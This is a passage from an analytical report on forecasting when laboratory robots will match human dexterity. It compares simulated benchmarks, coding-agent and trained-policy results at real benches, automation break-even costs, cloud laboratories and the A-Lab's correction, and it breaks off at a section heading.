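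This is useful evidence that realistic scenery helps a policy learn from very few real demonstrations, but it doesn't show whether the scores in the table are right. Wu and colleagues' real-robot experiment compared two kinds of training data, not a policy's simulated and real scores. The robot also had a different hand in the simulated version of the tube task that they scored.

### Why the scores don't form a trend

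Among the five projects, the best chance of finding a rate of progress is in the six LabUtopia tasks, because two groups tested policies on tasks with the same names about a year apart. These are the success rates in familiar settings.

| Task | ACT, tested by Li and colleagues in 2025 | LabVLA, tested by Ren and colleagues in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up | 82% | 49% |
| Press a button | 98% | 100% |
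| Open a door | 73% | 65% |
| Pour liquid | 75% | 43% |
| Heat a beaker | 87% | 83% |
| Transport a beaker | 78% | 86% |
| Average | 82% | 71% |

The decline in the table more likely comes from differences in how the two groups trained their policies, and possibly in the scenes they used, than from laboratory robots getting worse. The best robot models improved a great deal that year. A small policy trained on a narrow task can also beat a large general one, as ACT beat π0 in Pipette before Liu and colleagues added the extra data.

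The choice of tasks matters just as much. The first version of Pipette had 11 tasks, and the revised version added one in which the robot places a flask on a shaker. SmolVLA's average with the extra data fell from 74.7% to 71.8%, although its scores on the original 11 hadn't changed. DexBioLab's scores are much lower because its tasks are harder and its hands are more complicated. To measure progress, researchers would have to keep the tasks, scenes, robot and number of demonstrations fixed and test new policies every year.

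### Simulators that learn from video

A world model is a neural network that learns from recordings to predict what will happen next. Given the current camera image and a planned movement, it might predict the next few seconds of video, or just whether a cap will come off. Developers could use one instead of a physics simulator, either to train a policy within its predictions or to rank several policies by how often they seem to succeed there.

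World models learned from video are attractive for laboratories because many laboratory materials are hard to describe with equations. Nobody would have to work out the physics of a crinkling plastic bag if enough videos of bags were available. But a world model is likely to be least accurate about events that are rare in its training data, and people record far more successful demonstrations than spills. A model trained on few examples of jammed caps may predict that the cap comes off whenever a gripper turns it. A policy trained in that model would learn a movement that works only in the predicted video, and a ranking based on those predictions would score the policy too highly.

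The 2026 evidence on this is only indirect. In *What Matters for World Modeling in Vision-Language-Action Models?*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the policy itself to predict what would happen as well as to choose a movement. On LIBERO, a standard set of simulated household tasks, the best version raised the success rate from 96.7% to 98.6%. On LIBERO-Plus, which alters the scenes, the best version raised it from 71.8% to 76.2%.

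Most of the gain on LIBERO-Plus came from coping better with visual changes. When Ma and colleagues moved the camera, that version succeeded 59.7% of the time, compared with 48.2% without prediction. When they changed the robot's starting position, it gained only about two points, and the other three versions did worse than the policy without prediction. Predicting the general content of a scene helped in every design, but predicting detailed video did not reliably help in unfamiliar conditions.

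Fast-WAM's results in DexBioLab are just as mixed. It was the best of the four policies at attaching pipette tips and drawing up liquid, but it never tightened a cap or put a tube in the right slot. These tests evaluate policies that make predictions, so they don't establish that a world model can train a policy for real bench work, or that it can rank policies in the same order as tests on a real bench would.

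### When a simulated gain should change a forecast

A reasonable rule is for forecasters to move their predicted date earlier after a gain in simulation only if researchers have shown that simulated scores predict real success on the same tasks.

To show this, researchers would run several policies of varying quality on the same task in simulation and on a physical robot. Suppose five policies open simulated caps 20, 40, 60, 80 and 95% of the time, and real caps 10, 25, 45, 60 and 80% of the time. The simulator ranks the policies correctly and overestimates each success rate by 10 to 20 percentage points. A forecaster could then guess that a new policy with a simulated score of 70% would open about half of real caps. A policy with a simulated score of 99.8% would still need real trials, because that score lies outside the tested range.

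Comparing the policies reliably requires enough physical trials. A robot that succeeds in 12 of 20 trials could plausibly have a true success rate anywhere from about 39% to 78%, which is too wide a range to separate most of those five policies. With 60 successes in 100 trials, the range narrows to about 50% to 69%.

LabUtopia and Pipette include no physical results to compare with their simulation scores, and DexBioLab's experiment on a real arm tested something different. Their scores shouldn't make a forecast earlier, but DexBioLab's score of 0.7% on tightening caps shouldn't make it later either, because an inaccurate simulator can make a task too hard as easily as too easy.

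The rule applies to scores, so it doesn't exclude robots that learned in simulation. If a policy practises on virtual caps and then opens real ones in a laboratory, the real result counts in full, however crude the simulator was. A simulator that passes for lids hasn't passed for other tasks, so a forecaster could bring forward the date for loading and closing instruments without changing the date for opening bottles.

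## What robots have done at real laboratory benches

A simulation may get a bottle's friction, lighting or cap threads wrong. Testing with a real bottle removes that doubt, but few groups have tested robots on real laboratory equipment, and most of their results cover a single movement or one prepared procedure. The most useful comparison for forecasting is between vision-language-action models (VLAs) and coding agents, because VLAs improve with more robot data, while coding agents may improve whenever someone releases a better language model.

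### A kit for one arm

In September 2026, Oikawa and colleagues released WetRobo as a kit that a biologist could assemble and instruct in plain language. It includes two six-jointed arms, several cameras, a Petri dish, a 500 ml bottle and an incubator. Every reported trial used only one arm. The software consists of a basic control program, the recorded demonstrations and a file of instructions for the agent. The instructions are to keep the gripper level unless a task needs a tilt, to check the camera images before touching anything, and to measure positions again in each laboratory.

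The researchers gave the kit to OpenAI's Codex, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, and let it act without approval for each step. Its first task was to lift the lid of the Petri dish. The agent considered replaying a demonstration shifted to match the dish's current position, but it couldn't estimate the shift accurately enough. It then added SAM 3, an image model that outlines objects, to find the rim of the lid, and built a virtual copy of the bench to test possible grips. It also measured how far the gripper closed when empty, to tell whether it was holding anything. The agent lifted the lid and later reused parts of its code in the tasks with the bottle and the incubator.

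### Finding the bottle cap

A camera shows where the cap is in a picture, but moving the arm to it requires a distance in millimetres. Engineers often convert picture positions into distances by measuring the camera's position precisely, but that measurement becomes wrong if someone bumps the camera.

From its small test movements in the second laboratory, one along each of three axes, the agent worked out a grid of numbers *J* for each camera. Engineers call this an image Jacobian, and it gives the approximation

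Δ*u* ≈ *J* Δ*x*

where Δ*x* is a movement of the arm in millimetres and Δ*u* is the resulting shift in the picture in pixels. The agent can then work backwards from an error in the picture to the movement that corrects it. If moving 10 mm to the left shifts the picture by 40 pixels, for example, an error of 20 pixels needs a movement of about 5 mm. The approximation holds only near the place where the agent measured it, but measuring it again takes three small movements.

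This probably explains much of the agent's advantage over the VLA, a version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5. The VLA had learned from demonstrations in the first laboratory how pictures relate to movements, and it had no way to relearn this when the cameras and gripper changed.

The agent also had to recognise its failed grasps. Three times it closed the gripper on nothing, and each time the fingers closed as far as commanded and the load stayed at the level of an empty grip. After the agent changed the arm's orientation, the fingers stopped at 68% open instead of the commanded 50%, and the load was five to ten times as high. The agent twisted the cap three times, then lifted it slightly to confirm that it had a grip.

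| | First laboratory | Second laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Gripper | Driven by strings, no load reading | The arm's own, with a load reading |
| Cameras | 2 | 3 |
| How the agent checked its grip | Images and gripper opening | Gripper opening and load |
| How it avoided collisions | Tested movements in simulation | Stopped if a joint met too much resistance |
| Time to first grip | 62 minutes | 49 minutes |
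| Tokens used | 41.4 million | 23.0 million |
| VLA trained in the first laboratory | Succeeded | Failed |

The agent wrote quite different programs in the two laboratories because the equipment provided different information. An engineer would also have written different programs, but biologists rarely have an engineer available to help.

### The incubator door

The door took many more revisions. In the first laboratory, the agent used the recorded demonstrations to learn where the gripper should be relative to a small red label on the door. The alignment improved, but the gripper kept closing without a secure hold on the handle. The agent hadn't needed demonstrations for the cap in the second laboratory.

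The agent then added a test pull of 5 mm, followed by short pulls, each followed by a check. The checks detected slips but didn't prevent them, because the gripper was approaching the door at the wrong angle. The agent had been judging that angle partly from shadows. It switched to measuring the door's angle with a depth camera, turned the gripper to match, and opened the door. Detecting a failed grip is much easier than working out why it failed, and in a real experiment each wrong diagnosis could waste time and samples.

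Once it had a working program, the agent opened the same door again in 3 minutes 27 seconds, including some repairs to the code. In the second laboratory, it failed to open the door because it couldn't align the arm reliably from the camera images. It stopped safely before touching the door and moved the arm back to its starting position.

Oikawa and colleagues describe five attempts to adapt to a task in a particular laboratory, four of which succeeded. Even if those attempts were a fair sample, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 38% to 96%. The success rates they report for the cap exclude adaptation, so forecasters don't know how often the agent would produce a finished program. Measuring that would require starting the adaptation from scratch many times, with different models and equipment.

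The tasks were also very short. None involved putting the cap back on, handling liquid or carrying the dish. The Petri lid slipped after one successful lift.

### A trained policy on a cheap arm

One VLA's failure in one new laboratory is weak evidence against trained policies in general. *BioProVLA-Agent* gives a broader picture of what a small VLA can do at a real bench after being trained on the tasks there. The robot cost $800 to $850, and people recorded 100 demonstrations of each of 15 tasks. The table shows success rates for eight of the tasks.

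| Task | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Close the centrifuge lid | 100% |
| Throw away a centrifuge tube | 90% |
| Put a small freezer tube in its rack | 65% |
| Open the centrifuge lid | 57% |
| Unscrew a tube cap | 55% |
| Put a tube in the centrifuge | 48% |
| Pour waste liquid into a bottle | 37% |
| Tighten a tube cap | 33% |

Closing a lid was easy for the real robot and tightening a cap was hard, as in DexBioLab's simulated tests. The real robot succeeded at tightening caps far more often than DexBioLab's best policy did, but the robots and caps were different.

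The researchers also tested short sequences, such as opening the centrifuge, inserting a tube and closing the lid. The robot's 57% completion rate for that sequence is the share of individual steps it completed. Multiplying the success rates of the three steps gives an estimate that the whole sequence might work about 27% of the time.

Overexposing the camera images also lowered the original VLA's success rate at tightening caps, from 28% to 12%. Training with artificially altered lighting raised it only to 17%. A second model checked from images whether each step was ready to start or had finished, and it was right in 62 of 75 cases. At that accuracy, it would catch many failures, but in a long procedure it would also miss some and raise false alarms.

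### Programs written by engineers

The most reliable results come from robots that follow programs engineers wrote in advance. *RoboCulture* (Angers, Darvish and colleagues, 2025) describes a single arm that grows yeast using a motorised pipette designed to fit its gripper. To put the pipette into a well, the program compares the positions of the tip and the well in the camera image and moves the arm until they match. The WetRobo agent found its cap in a similar way.

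The researchers put a 96-well plate in six random positions and had the robot try every well at each position. It succeeded in 570 of 576 attempts (99.0%), and 92.4% of attempts needed no retry. All six failures happened in three of the positions, so they probably weren't independent.

Attaching a fresh pipette tip requires a different method because the pipette blocks the camera's view. The robot presses the pipette against the tip and moves it in a small spiral until the force drops, which means the two have lined up. It attached and removed tips in all 36 trials, and the search took nine seconds on average. This result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 8%.

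The team then ran a yeast experiment for 15 hours. Every five minutes the robot stopped the shaker, photographed the wells and estimated growth from their brightness. When growth in a group of wells slowed, the robot divided the yeast among fresh wells. The yeast in the new wells grew as expected, and wells containing only medium stayed clear, which suggests that the robot hadn't contaminated them.

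Angers and colleagues call the experiment fully autonomous, but a person filled the plate at the start and triggered the splitting as a safety precaution. Someone also told the robot to split the slowest group early because time was running out. Yeast growing in liquid is easier to handle than the HeLa cells in the passaging protocol, which must be loosened from plastic without damage.

Robots were culturing more delicate cells years earlier. In *Robotic search for optimal cell culture in regenerative medicine*, Kanda, Tsuzuki and colleagues (2022) used Maholo, a two-armed laboratory robot, to turn stem cells into retinal cells. According to the commentary *Implementing robotics and artificial intelligence*, an algorithm used images of the cells to choose new culture conditions, and within three rounds it found conditions that produced cells good enough for therapy research. The commentary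 adds that the platform needs further work before it can handle the whole process.

Newer purpose-built systems also depend on people. The platform in *BioMARS 2.0* (2026) has four robot arms, a mobile robot for transport, and stations that open containers and count cells. People oversaw preparation, handoffs and recovery from problems, and the researchers did the drug testing themselves. Unexpected events are likely in much of this work, and a fixed program is least useful when they happen.

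### Coding agents outside the laboratory

Other groups have tested coding agents on harder movements than lifting a cap, though not with laboratory equipment. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents eight two-armed robots. The agents had to insert pins into 4 mm holes, fit graphics processors into sockets, cut zip ties and push a T-shaped block into position.

People first helped the agents build programs that could reset each task and check whether an attempt had succeeded. For the checks, people supplied a few minutes of recorded successes and failures. The agents then worked alone, testing ideas on the robots and rewriting their code based on the results. They often trained neural networks, so a coding agent and a trained policy can be parts of the same system.

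Xiao and colleagues report success rates of up to 99%, but they count a success if the robot completes the task within a limit of eight retries. Eight independent tries with a 44% chance of success each would also give 99%. The robot's tries weren't independent, because it could respond to what had gone wrong, and the researchers reasonably argue that recovery is part of the skill. But a laboratory needs to know the first-try success rate when a failure would spill the sample.

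All three coding agents in the study learned to push the block in simulation using programs alone, but two of them failed with the physical robot. In later tasks, the researchers encouraged the agents to combine programs with trained policies.

Using eight robots instead of one cut the time needed to learn pin insertion from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. But the agents used disproportionately more tokens, and each robot spent more time idle while the agents read one another's work.

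Practice of this kind requires a task that can be reset. A robot can pull out a pin and reinsert it repeatedly, but it can't undo the effect of trypsin on a flask of cells. The agents could practise much of the handling with water and empty flasks. Checking the results automatically would be harder, because a program can check a zip tie in a fraction of a second, whereas damage to cells may take days to appear.

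### Whether robots inherit progress in language models

The argument for faster progress is that a laboratory robot arm could improve as soon as a better language model comes out. Engineers have already written tools that find objects in images and plan an arm's movements. A coding agent writes the program that connects these tools, so a model that writes and debugs programs better should make the robot more capable without anyone first collecting new robot data.

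Ken Goldberg, who estimated the 100,000-year data gap, is an author of both ENPIRE and *CaP-X* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). *CaP-X* tests this argument more directly by having 12 language models write control programs for seven simulated tasks. Newer models did better, but with only one attempt, none matched the programs written by experienced people. The newest models dated from late 2025, so current ones may come closer.

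Those scores come from simulation, but CaP-X also includes a small test of whether they predict physical results. Fu and colleagues trained a small language model in simulation to write robot programs, then ran its programs on a real arm, making 25 attempts at each task.

| Who wrote the program | Lift a cube, simulated | Lift a cube, real | Stack cubes, simulated | Stack cubes, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
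| Small model before practice | 25% | 24% | 4% | 12% |
| Small model after practice | 80% | 84% | 44% | 76% |
| Human experts | 93% | 92% | 73% | 84% |

The simulator ranked the three models correctly on both tasks. It was accurate for lifting but underestimated the practised model's stacking by 32 percentage points. The correct ranking makes it more believable that newer models would also do better on real robots, at least with cubes. The comparison also shows that training a language model without real robot data can improve a physical robot's performance.

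Even experts who had programmed robots for years failed to stack the cubes in 16% of the real trials, so some of the failures probably came from the cameras, the gripper or the tools that planned the movements. A better language model can work around some of these problems by checking and retrying, but it can't recover information that the sensors never recorded.

RoboCulture suggests that the limit is fairly high when engineers choose suitable equipment. If engineers can write a program that attaches 36 pipette tips in a row, a good enough coding agent should be able to write one too. A forecaster could therefore expect coding agents to take over the tasks that engineers have already programmed reliably first. The argument is weaker for tasks that engineers have never managed to program, such as opening the clear bag around a stack of flasks. A coding agent might have to train a policy for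 those, as the agents in ENPIRE did. It would then need robot data after all, although the robots could collect much of it themselves.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) notes that a policy that grasps objects more reliably doesn't become any better at rewriting its own training program. In ENPIRE the coding agent does the rewriting, so improvement would speed up in later rounds only if the agents or tools got better or lessons carried over from earlier tasks.

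Researchers could test the argument in a laboratory with existing robots by giving the WetRobo kit to several generations of language models, starting from the same code each time, and comparing how often and how quickly each one removes the cap. A clear improvement from one model to the next would be a good reason to bring forecasts forward. Oikawa and colleagues tested only one model, so their result can't show a trend.

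### Speed, touch and force

An agent that needs about 50 minutes to learn each of the 30 steps in a cell-culture session would take 25 hours to learn them all, far more than the working day that threshold B might allow. That estimate is probably too high, because many steps are similar and the agent can reuse code. The second run of the door task was much faster than the first. In ENPIRE, written notes on inserting pins also helped the agents with the graphics processors.

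A finished program can still run slowly. Reopening the incubator took 3 minutes 27 seconds, which would use up most of the five minutes that the cells spend in trypsin. However, the language model doesn't have to run between movements, because it can write a program that reacts by itself. The robots in ENPIRE received new commands 30 times a second.

A lack of touch is harder to compensate for in software. WetRobo and ENPIRE both used readings from the gripper as a substitute, and Xiao and colleagues found them crucial for detecting slips. These readings can show that the gripper is holding something, but they give little information about where the fingers are touching it or whether a cap has started crooked on its thread.

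Hardware can partly solve the problem of fine force control. ENPIRE's grippers squeeze only up to a set force, so a bad contact usually stalls the robot instead of breaking something, which would help with thin plastic tubes. RoboCulture's motorised pipette removes the need for another delicate movement. Neither solution helps when the right force changes during the movement, as it does when someone tightens a cap until it seals.

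Better language models may help robots with sight sooner than with touch. In CaP-X, models did worse when given raw camera images between attempts than when given text alone, and describing the changes in words worked better. In ENPIRE a few months later, Codex learned a simplified block-pushing task fastest when it could see the images directly. The tasks and models were different, so this is only a hint that newer models have become better at using images.

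### What companies have shown

Michelle Lee of Medra AI made claims to Nautilus about prices and dates, but they don't include how often the company's robots finish a procedure without help, so we can't use them to place the company at any threshold.

In May 2026, Genesis AI released a robot foundation model and a human-like hand. The company's *GENE-26.5* (2026) lists laboratory work among the tasks the system can do. Its website includes a pipetting video that the company labels as autonomous and at normal speed. The Robot Report covered the launch but attributed the claim of human-level dexterity to the company and its video.

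The best figures also come from Genesis. According to Notebookcheck, the company told Business Insider that many individual steps succeed 90 to 95% of the time and that the robot works at 60 to 70% of human speed. It cracks an egg with one hand successfully about half the time. In the launch video, the robot makes a 20-step meal that includes a one-handed egg crack. If each of the other 19 steps succeeded 90 to 95% of the time and the robot could not retry any step, it would finish the meal once in every 5 to 15 attempts. A video of a successful attempt does not necessarily show how many attempts came before it.

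None of these figures is specific to pipetting. A laboratory would also want to know how much liquid the robot dispensed, which viewers can't judge from a video. RoboCulture measured this by weighing the liquid from its pipette, and the errors were well within the international standard. Genesis could run the same test cheaply.

Genesis's claim about training data may be more important. According to i-SCOOP, Genesis says many of the demonstrated skills needed less than an hour of robot data each, which is similar to what Generalist claims for GEN-1. If outside groups confirmed this, the coding agents' main advantage over trained policies would shrink.

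### Which thresholds the results reach

| System | Physical result | Closest threshold | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| WetRobo | Short tasks, with one repeated in a second laboratory | B | A whole procedure and many fresh starts |
| ENPIRE and CaP-X | Precise assembly and simple stacking | None directly | Laboratory work |
| BioProVLA-Agent | 15 tasks and some short sequences | A | Reliability |
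| RoboCulture | A 15-hour yeast experiment | A | Running without human decisions, and repeated runs |
| Maholo | Three rounds of stem-cell culture | A | End-to-end operation |
| BioMARS 2.0 | Automated cell handling and culture | A | Preparation, handoffs and recovery without people |
| GENE-26.5 | A video of pipetting | Unclear | A measured success rate and an outside test |

All of these results come from the systems' own developers. The engineered systems come closest to A because they carry out long procedures in rooms prepared for them. WetRobo provides the best evidence about B because its agent adapted to a second laboratory, though only for one short action. No system has yet carried out a long procedure in an unfamiliar laboratory.

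Threshold C is even harder to assess, because WetRobo's token counts and the price of BioProVLA-Agent's arm cover only part of the cost of a one-off procedure. The full cost also includes people's time, failed attempts and ruined samples, and it depends heavily on how much of the procedure a laboratory can redesign to suit the robot.

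## Doing laboratory work without human-like hands

If laboratories redesign procedures to avoid the steps that robots do badly, AI systems might direct some kinds of experiments with very little human handling, long before robots match human hands. Two well-known projects, one making proteins and the other inorganic powders, have already come fairly close to this. How much other work can be done this way depends largely on cost, because engineers have to prepare a machine for each procedure before it saves any time.

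### When a machine pays for itself

To program a liquid handler, an automation engineer specifies every transfer between wells and enters the dimensions of each plate. She also adjusts how fast the machine draws up and releases each liquid, which takes more trial and error for a thick liquid such as glycerol than for water.

In one published example, setup takes 40 hours for a moderately complex procedure, which costs $4,000 at $100 an hour. That adds a negligible $0.40 per run over 10,000 identical runs, but $80 per run over 50, at which point the laboratory might as well pay a person to do the work.

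The break-even point follows from comparing the two totals. If setup costs *S*, each machine run costs *r* and each run by hand costs *h*, then *N* runs cost *S* + *rN* by machine and *hN* by hand. The totals are equal when

*N* = *S* / (*h* − *r*)

Suppose a job takes a person an hour, at $50 an hour, and the machine costs $20 per run. Each run then saves $30, and the machine pays for itself after 134 runs. A ten-minute job costs only about $8 by hand, less than the machine run, so automating it would never save money.

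Suppose, for illustration, that a coding agent cuts the engineer's time from 40 hours to one. Setup would then cost $100, and the one-hour procedure would break even after four runs.

| Procedure | Saving per run | Runs to break even, $4,000 setup | Runs to break even, $100 setup (illustrative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour by hand | $30 | 134 | 4 |
| Three hours by hand | $130 | 31 | 1 |
| One hour by hand, but someone watches the machine for half an hour | $5 | 800 | 20 |

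Supervision can matter as much as programming. Half an hour of watching the robot costs $25, which uses up most of the saving and raises the break-even point sixfold. A robot that recovers from its own mistakes would therefore help even in a laboratory where setup was cheap.

One hour is optimistic for a whole procedure, since the WetRobo agent needed about that long to work out a single grip. Setup also includes physical work. Smith and colleagues, who connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's cloud laboratory, chose the dispenser settings for their reagents after testing them by hand. If such tests used $300 of materials, setup would cost $400 instead of $100, and the one-hour procedure would break even after 14 runs instead of four.

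*N* also counts only runs of the same procedure. A biologist who changes the protocol after seeing a result may have to pay for much of the setup again. Cheaper setup would therefore help most in exploratory research, where few procedures are run 134 times.

### Sharing the machines

The calculation so far leaves out the price of the machine. A liquid handler that costs $100,000 and lasts five years adds $20 to the cost of each run in a laboratory that uses it 1,000 times a year, but $400 in one that uses it 50 times. Cloud laboratories can lower this amount by sharing their machines among many customers.

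Ginkgo now sells such a service. According to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?*, a scientist submits an experiment, accepts a cost estimate and gets the data back without visiting the laboratory. At a demonstration in February 2026, visitors typed requests in plain language, and by the afternoon the machines were running dozens of experiments at once. Ginkgo's chief executive, Jason Kelly, says his laboratory is roughly where Waymo's cars were five years ago. The service was getting only a handful of new inquiries a day.

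Transcriptic, founded in 2012, offered a general service much earlier, but it had difficulties, mostly with logistics rather than robots. Customers had to buy their own enzymes, ship them to the facility and pay to have them moved into suitable tubes. This took so much effort that they might as well have done the experiment themselves. Companies that only sequence DNA have had an easier time, because scientists just mail a tube and wait for the result.

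A cloud laboratory is most useful to an AI system when the operator supplies the materials as well as the machines. Otherwise a person still has to prepare and pack the samples.

### What people did in the protein experiment

Cell-free protein synthesis suited Ginkgo's machines unusually well. It makes proteins in a liquid mixture without living cells, and the test protein glows, so a plate reader can measure how much was made. Each reaction was only 20 µl, and a 384-well plate held 78 different mixtures, with four copies of each.

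GPT-5 chose the mixtures, but Ginkgo's staff wrote all the programs that moved the plates and liquids. Another program rejected designs that the machines couldn't carry out. Smith and colleagues asked GPT-5 for twice as many designs as they needed because some failed this check. Only two of the 480 plates that went ahead had fundamental design flaws. In one, GPT-5 made a unit conversion error, and every well contained only glucose and ribose.

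Setup was cheap per mixture because there were so many runs. Even at $40,000, ten times the figure in the published example, it would have cost about $1.35 for each of the 29,527 mixtures.

Much of the remaining work was manual:

- Eight people prepared, loaded and unloaded supplies or did experiments by hand.
- Six people monitored the laboratory remotely.
- Staff grew bacteria and broke them open to make the cell extract that produces the protein.
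- Staff built the DNA template, and an outside company produced it in bulk.

People also had to fix the chemistry. In the first round, copies of the same mixture varied by more than 40%, according to GPT-5's notes. The staff diluted some stock solutions and changed others to stop solids from forming, and the typical variation within a plate fell to 17%. Before the fourth round, they improved the DNA and the cell extract. In that round, GPT-5 also gained internet access and a paper describing the previous record. Costs then fell sharply, but nobody can say how much of the improvement came from GPT-5.

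The machines' plate format also affected the results. Reactions in small wells get less oxygen than reactions in tubes, which probably explains why the $422 mixture did so much worse in plates. A slightly more expensive mixture, at $430 a gram, performed as well in tubes and made 0.72 grams of protein per litre in plates, nearly three times the previous best for plates, although its results varied widely. A laboratory that redesigns a procedure for machines may therefore have to optimise the recipe again.

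Smith and colleagues all work or used to work for the two companies, which also paid for the study. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) notes that the result covers one protein and one production system, and that people had to oversee reagent handling and improvements to the protocol. The team also tried one of the mixtures on 12 other proteins and detected nine of them.

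The experiment still supports the claim that handling can stop being the main limit before robots become dexterous. The robots didn't need fingers to test thousands of mixtures, and people did most of the awkward work before the plates started moving. Other limits became more important. For example, some plates stayed in the incubator for 30 hours instead of 20 when the cloud laboratory was busy.

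### The A-Lab and its correction

Powders are harder for machines than liquids, because they differ in how they flow, pack and crush. The A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic compounds from them. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, describe how its engineers avoided some of the difficulty by temporarily turning the powder into a liquid:

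1. A machine weighs the powders into a vial and mixes them with ethanol.
2. An automated pipette moves the slurry into a small ceramic crucible, where it dries.
3. A robot arm puts the crucible into a furnace.
4. A shaker grinds the cooled product with a ball.
5. Another arm tips the powder through a mesh onto a holder and puts it into an X-ray instrument, which helps identify what has formed.

The arms have simple grippers, some custom-made for particular containers. One machine had a button that the robots couldn't press, so the team attached a fake finger to it, according to Scientific American.

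People loaded the powders and containers, cleaned the sample holders, refilled supplies and dealt with faults. Over 18 months and 2,455 samples, Szymanski and colleagues recorded an average fault rate of about 3.9%. Mechanical problems, such as an arm failing to pick something up, caused 89% of the faults. Each fault paused the affected part of the work until a person stepped in. At night, a student gets an alert and can try to fix the problem remotely.

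If the 3.9% applies separately to each of the five tasks in the A-Lab's schedule, about 18% of samples would have at least one fault. The other 82% would need no human help, which puts the A-Lab close to threshold A for this procedure. The laboratory lost only about 0.5% of its samples, all to broken crucibles, partly because a dry powder can wait until a student is awake to fix a fault. The same delay would ruin a flask of cells in trypsin.

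The A-Lab became famous for the claim that it had made 41 novel compounds from 58 targets in 17 days, figures given in the review *Artificial Intelligence Empowered New Materials*. Other scientists then questioned whether the compounds were new and whether the X-ray data identified them clearly. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explained in *Author Correction* (January 2026) that the materials were new to the A-Lab's prediction system but "not necessarily new to science". They removed one compound that had been in the training data by mistake and reclassified four others as inconclusive. The corrected result is 36 compounds from 57 targets.

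The correction matters a great deal for forecasts of automated discovery, but much less for forecasts of when robots will match human hands, because the critics questioned what the powders were, not whether robots had weighed, heated and measured them. Even when a robot carries out every step correctly, people may still have to identify what it made.

Some of the A-Lab's reactions were too slow. Chemists often deal with this by grinding the product and heating it again, but the lab's decision program didn't include this small variation in the procedure. When people ground five failed products by hand and reheated them, they made one more of the target compounds.

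### Carroll's coconut

In the first year of his doctorate, the biologist Andrew Carroll cycled to a supermarket to buy a fresh coconut. He wanted to watch plant cells rebuild their walls, and coconut water contains substances that help them do it. Harshly processed coconut water doesn't work, so he cracked the coconut in the laboratory and filtered the water himself.

Carroll thinks research depends on a very long list of jobs like this, each too rare to justify its own machine. Companies will automate the most valuable procedures first and work down the list. AI can help them move faster by designing experiments and improving protocols, but on his account it won't change which kinds of task suit automation. He therefore expects that most of the rare procedures won't be automated until around the time robots can do skilled trades in general, or later. His comparison includes plumbing, electrical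 work and vehicle repair.

He predicts the order in which robots will learn tasks. He doesn't claim that any task will stay beyond them, and he accepts that people who say AI can't do something have a poor record. His argument gives no date. If robots learned plumbing in 2030 and rare laboratory work in 2031, both he and someone who had forecast fast progress would have been right.

Carroll's first premise, that the list of procedures is long, is believable. The protein experiment and the A-Lab support it, because even in these heavily automated projects people did the odd jobs, such as checking solutions for solids and regrinding a few powders. But Carroll worked with plants, which he says are among the systems that suit liquid handlers least. We also can't infer from a long list how much time the procedures take. A laboratory might use 100 procedures in a year and spend most of its hours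 on ten of them.

The premise that automation proceeds one procedure at a time is weaker, because it depends on setup staying expensive. If setup costs $4,000 per procedure, a laboratory will choose what to automate mostly by how often it runs each procedure. At $100, even a procedure that a biologist repeats four times may be worth automating, and the physical difficulty of the steps matters more than how common the procedure is. Laboratories could then automate rare procedures before common ones if the rare ones involve only plates and liquids.

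Rare procedures also share many of their steps. Two experiments that nobody has ever automated may both consist of uncapping tubes, adding liquid, spinning and waiting. A robot that learned to uncap tubes reliably would bring both closer to automation. BioMARS already builds its procedures from 11 machine functions. Carroll's argument is stronger for a procedure with a unique step, like cracking the coconut.

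Robots could become capable of laboratory work either before or after plumbing. A plumber works in cramped, unfamiliar spaces and often has to use a lot of force, whereas a laboratory bench is flat and well lit, and most things on it are light. That suggests laboratory robots could come first. But household and trade work is a much bigger market, so developers may collect far more data on it than on laboratory work. Bench work also has its own difficulties, such as maintaining sterility and handling clear plastic.

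A laboratory could test Carroll's prediction by listing 50 procedures it ran fewer than five times last year and counting how many a robot could complete without new engineering. If a robot could complete 30 of them while robots still couldn't fit a tap, Carroll would be wrong about the order.

The share of research that machines do would be a misleading measure of robots' abilities. Carroll has noticed that funders and executives favour projects that produce large datasets, because the value of such datasets is easy to explain. If money moves from plant microscopy to automated screening, machines will do a larger share of laboratory work even if no robot has gained a new ability.

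### Three classes of ordinary work

Laboratory work falls roughly into three classes, according to what would have to change before a machine could do it.

| Class | What puts work in it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Already machine-friendly | Liquids or samples in standard containers, and an instrument that reads the result | Mixing reactions in plates, heating cycles, plate reading, routine DNA sequencing |
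| Convertible | A new container, material or measurement removes the awkward handling | Passaging cells at a prepared bench, growing yeast in plates, making compounds from powders |
| Dependent on hands | Objects that vary, bend or tear, or a sample that nobody can standardise | Opening bags of flasks, operating on a mouse brain, clearing a jammed machine, cracking a coconut |

Laboratory work that already suits machines doesn't need better robots. The main questions are how many runs a laboratory has and who loads the machine. At the high end, the drug company Recursion can run up to 2.2 million experiments a week on plates with 1,536 wells, according to Scientific American.

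Adapting a procedure so that it doesn't need human-like hands takes an engineer, or perhaps a coding agent, and then proof that the new version gives the same result. BioMARS passed that test for one cell line. The protein reactions changed substantially when they moved from tubes to plates. Biologists can sometimes choose different material instead, which is easier. Some cell lines grow floating in the medium, so passaging them doesn't require trypsin, but they don't help a biologist studying cells that attach to a surface.

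Forecasts of dexterity matter most for work that depends on hands. Robots with better touch and recovery and models that cope with unfamiliar objects would both help here. Carroll's prediction is most likely to be right about this kind of work.

Most procedures include steps from more than one class, and the timing of the manual steps can matter more than their number. One person can unwrap ten items in a single visit before the experiment starts, but a single manual step six hours later requires someone to come back. The protein experiment ran at such a large scale partly because most of its manual work came at the beginning or the end.

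Engineers could automate most of the handwork in the HeLa session by adding stations like those in BioMARS. Opening the bag of sterile flasks would still take hands, but it can happen before the session begins. If the supplier packed the flasks in a rigid tray with a lid that a simple gripper could lift, a machine could do that step too.

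## From the evidence to dates

Andrew Carroll expects robots to learn rare laboratory jobs at about the time they learn plumbing, but he gives no year for either. Anyone who needs a year can extend a measured trend, look at how long similar technologies took, or collect published forecasts. These forecasts are the least useful of the three, mainly because most of them concern a different question.

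### Halving the failure rate

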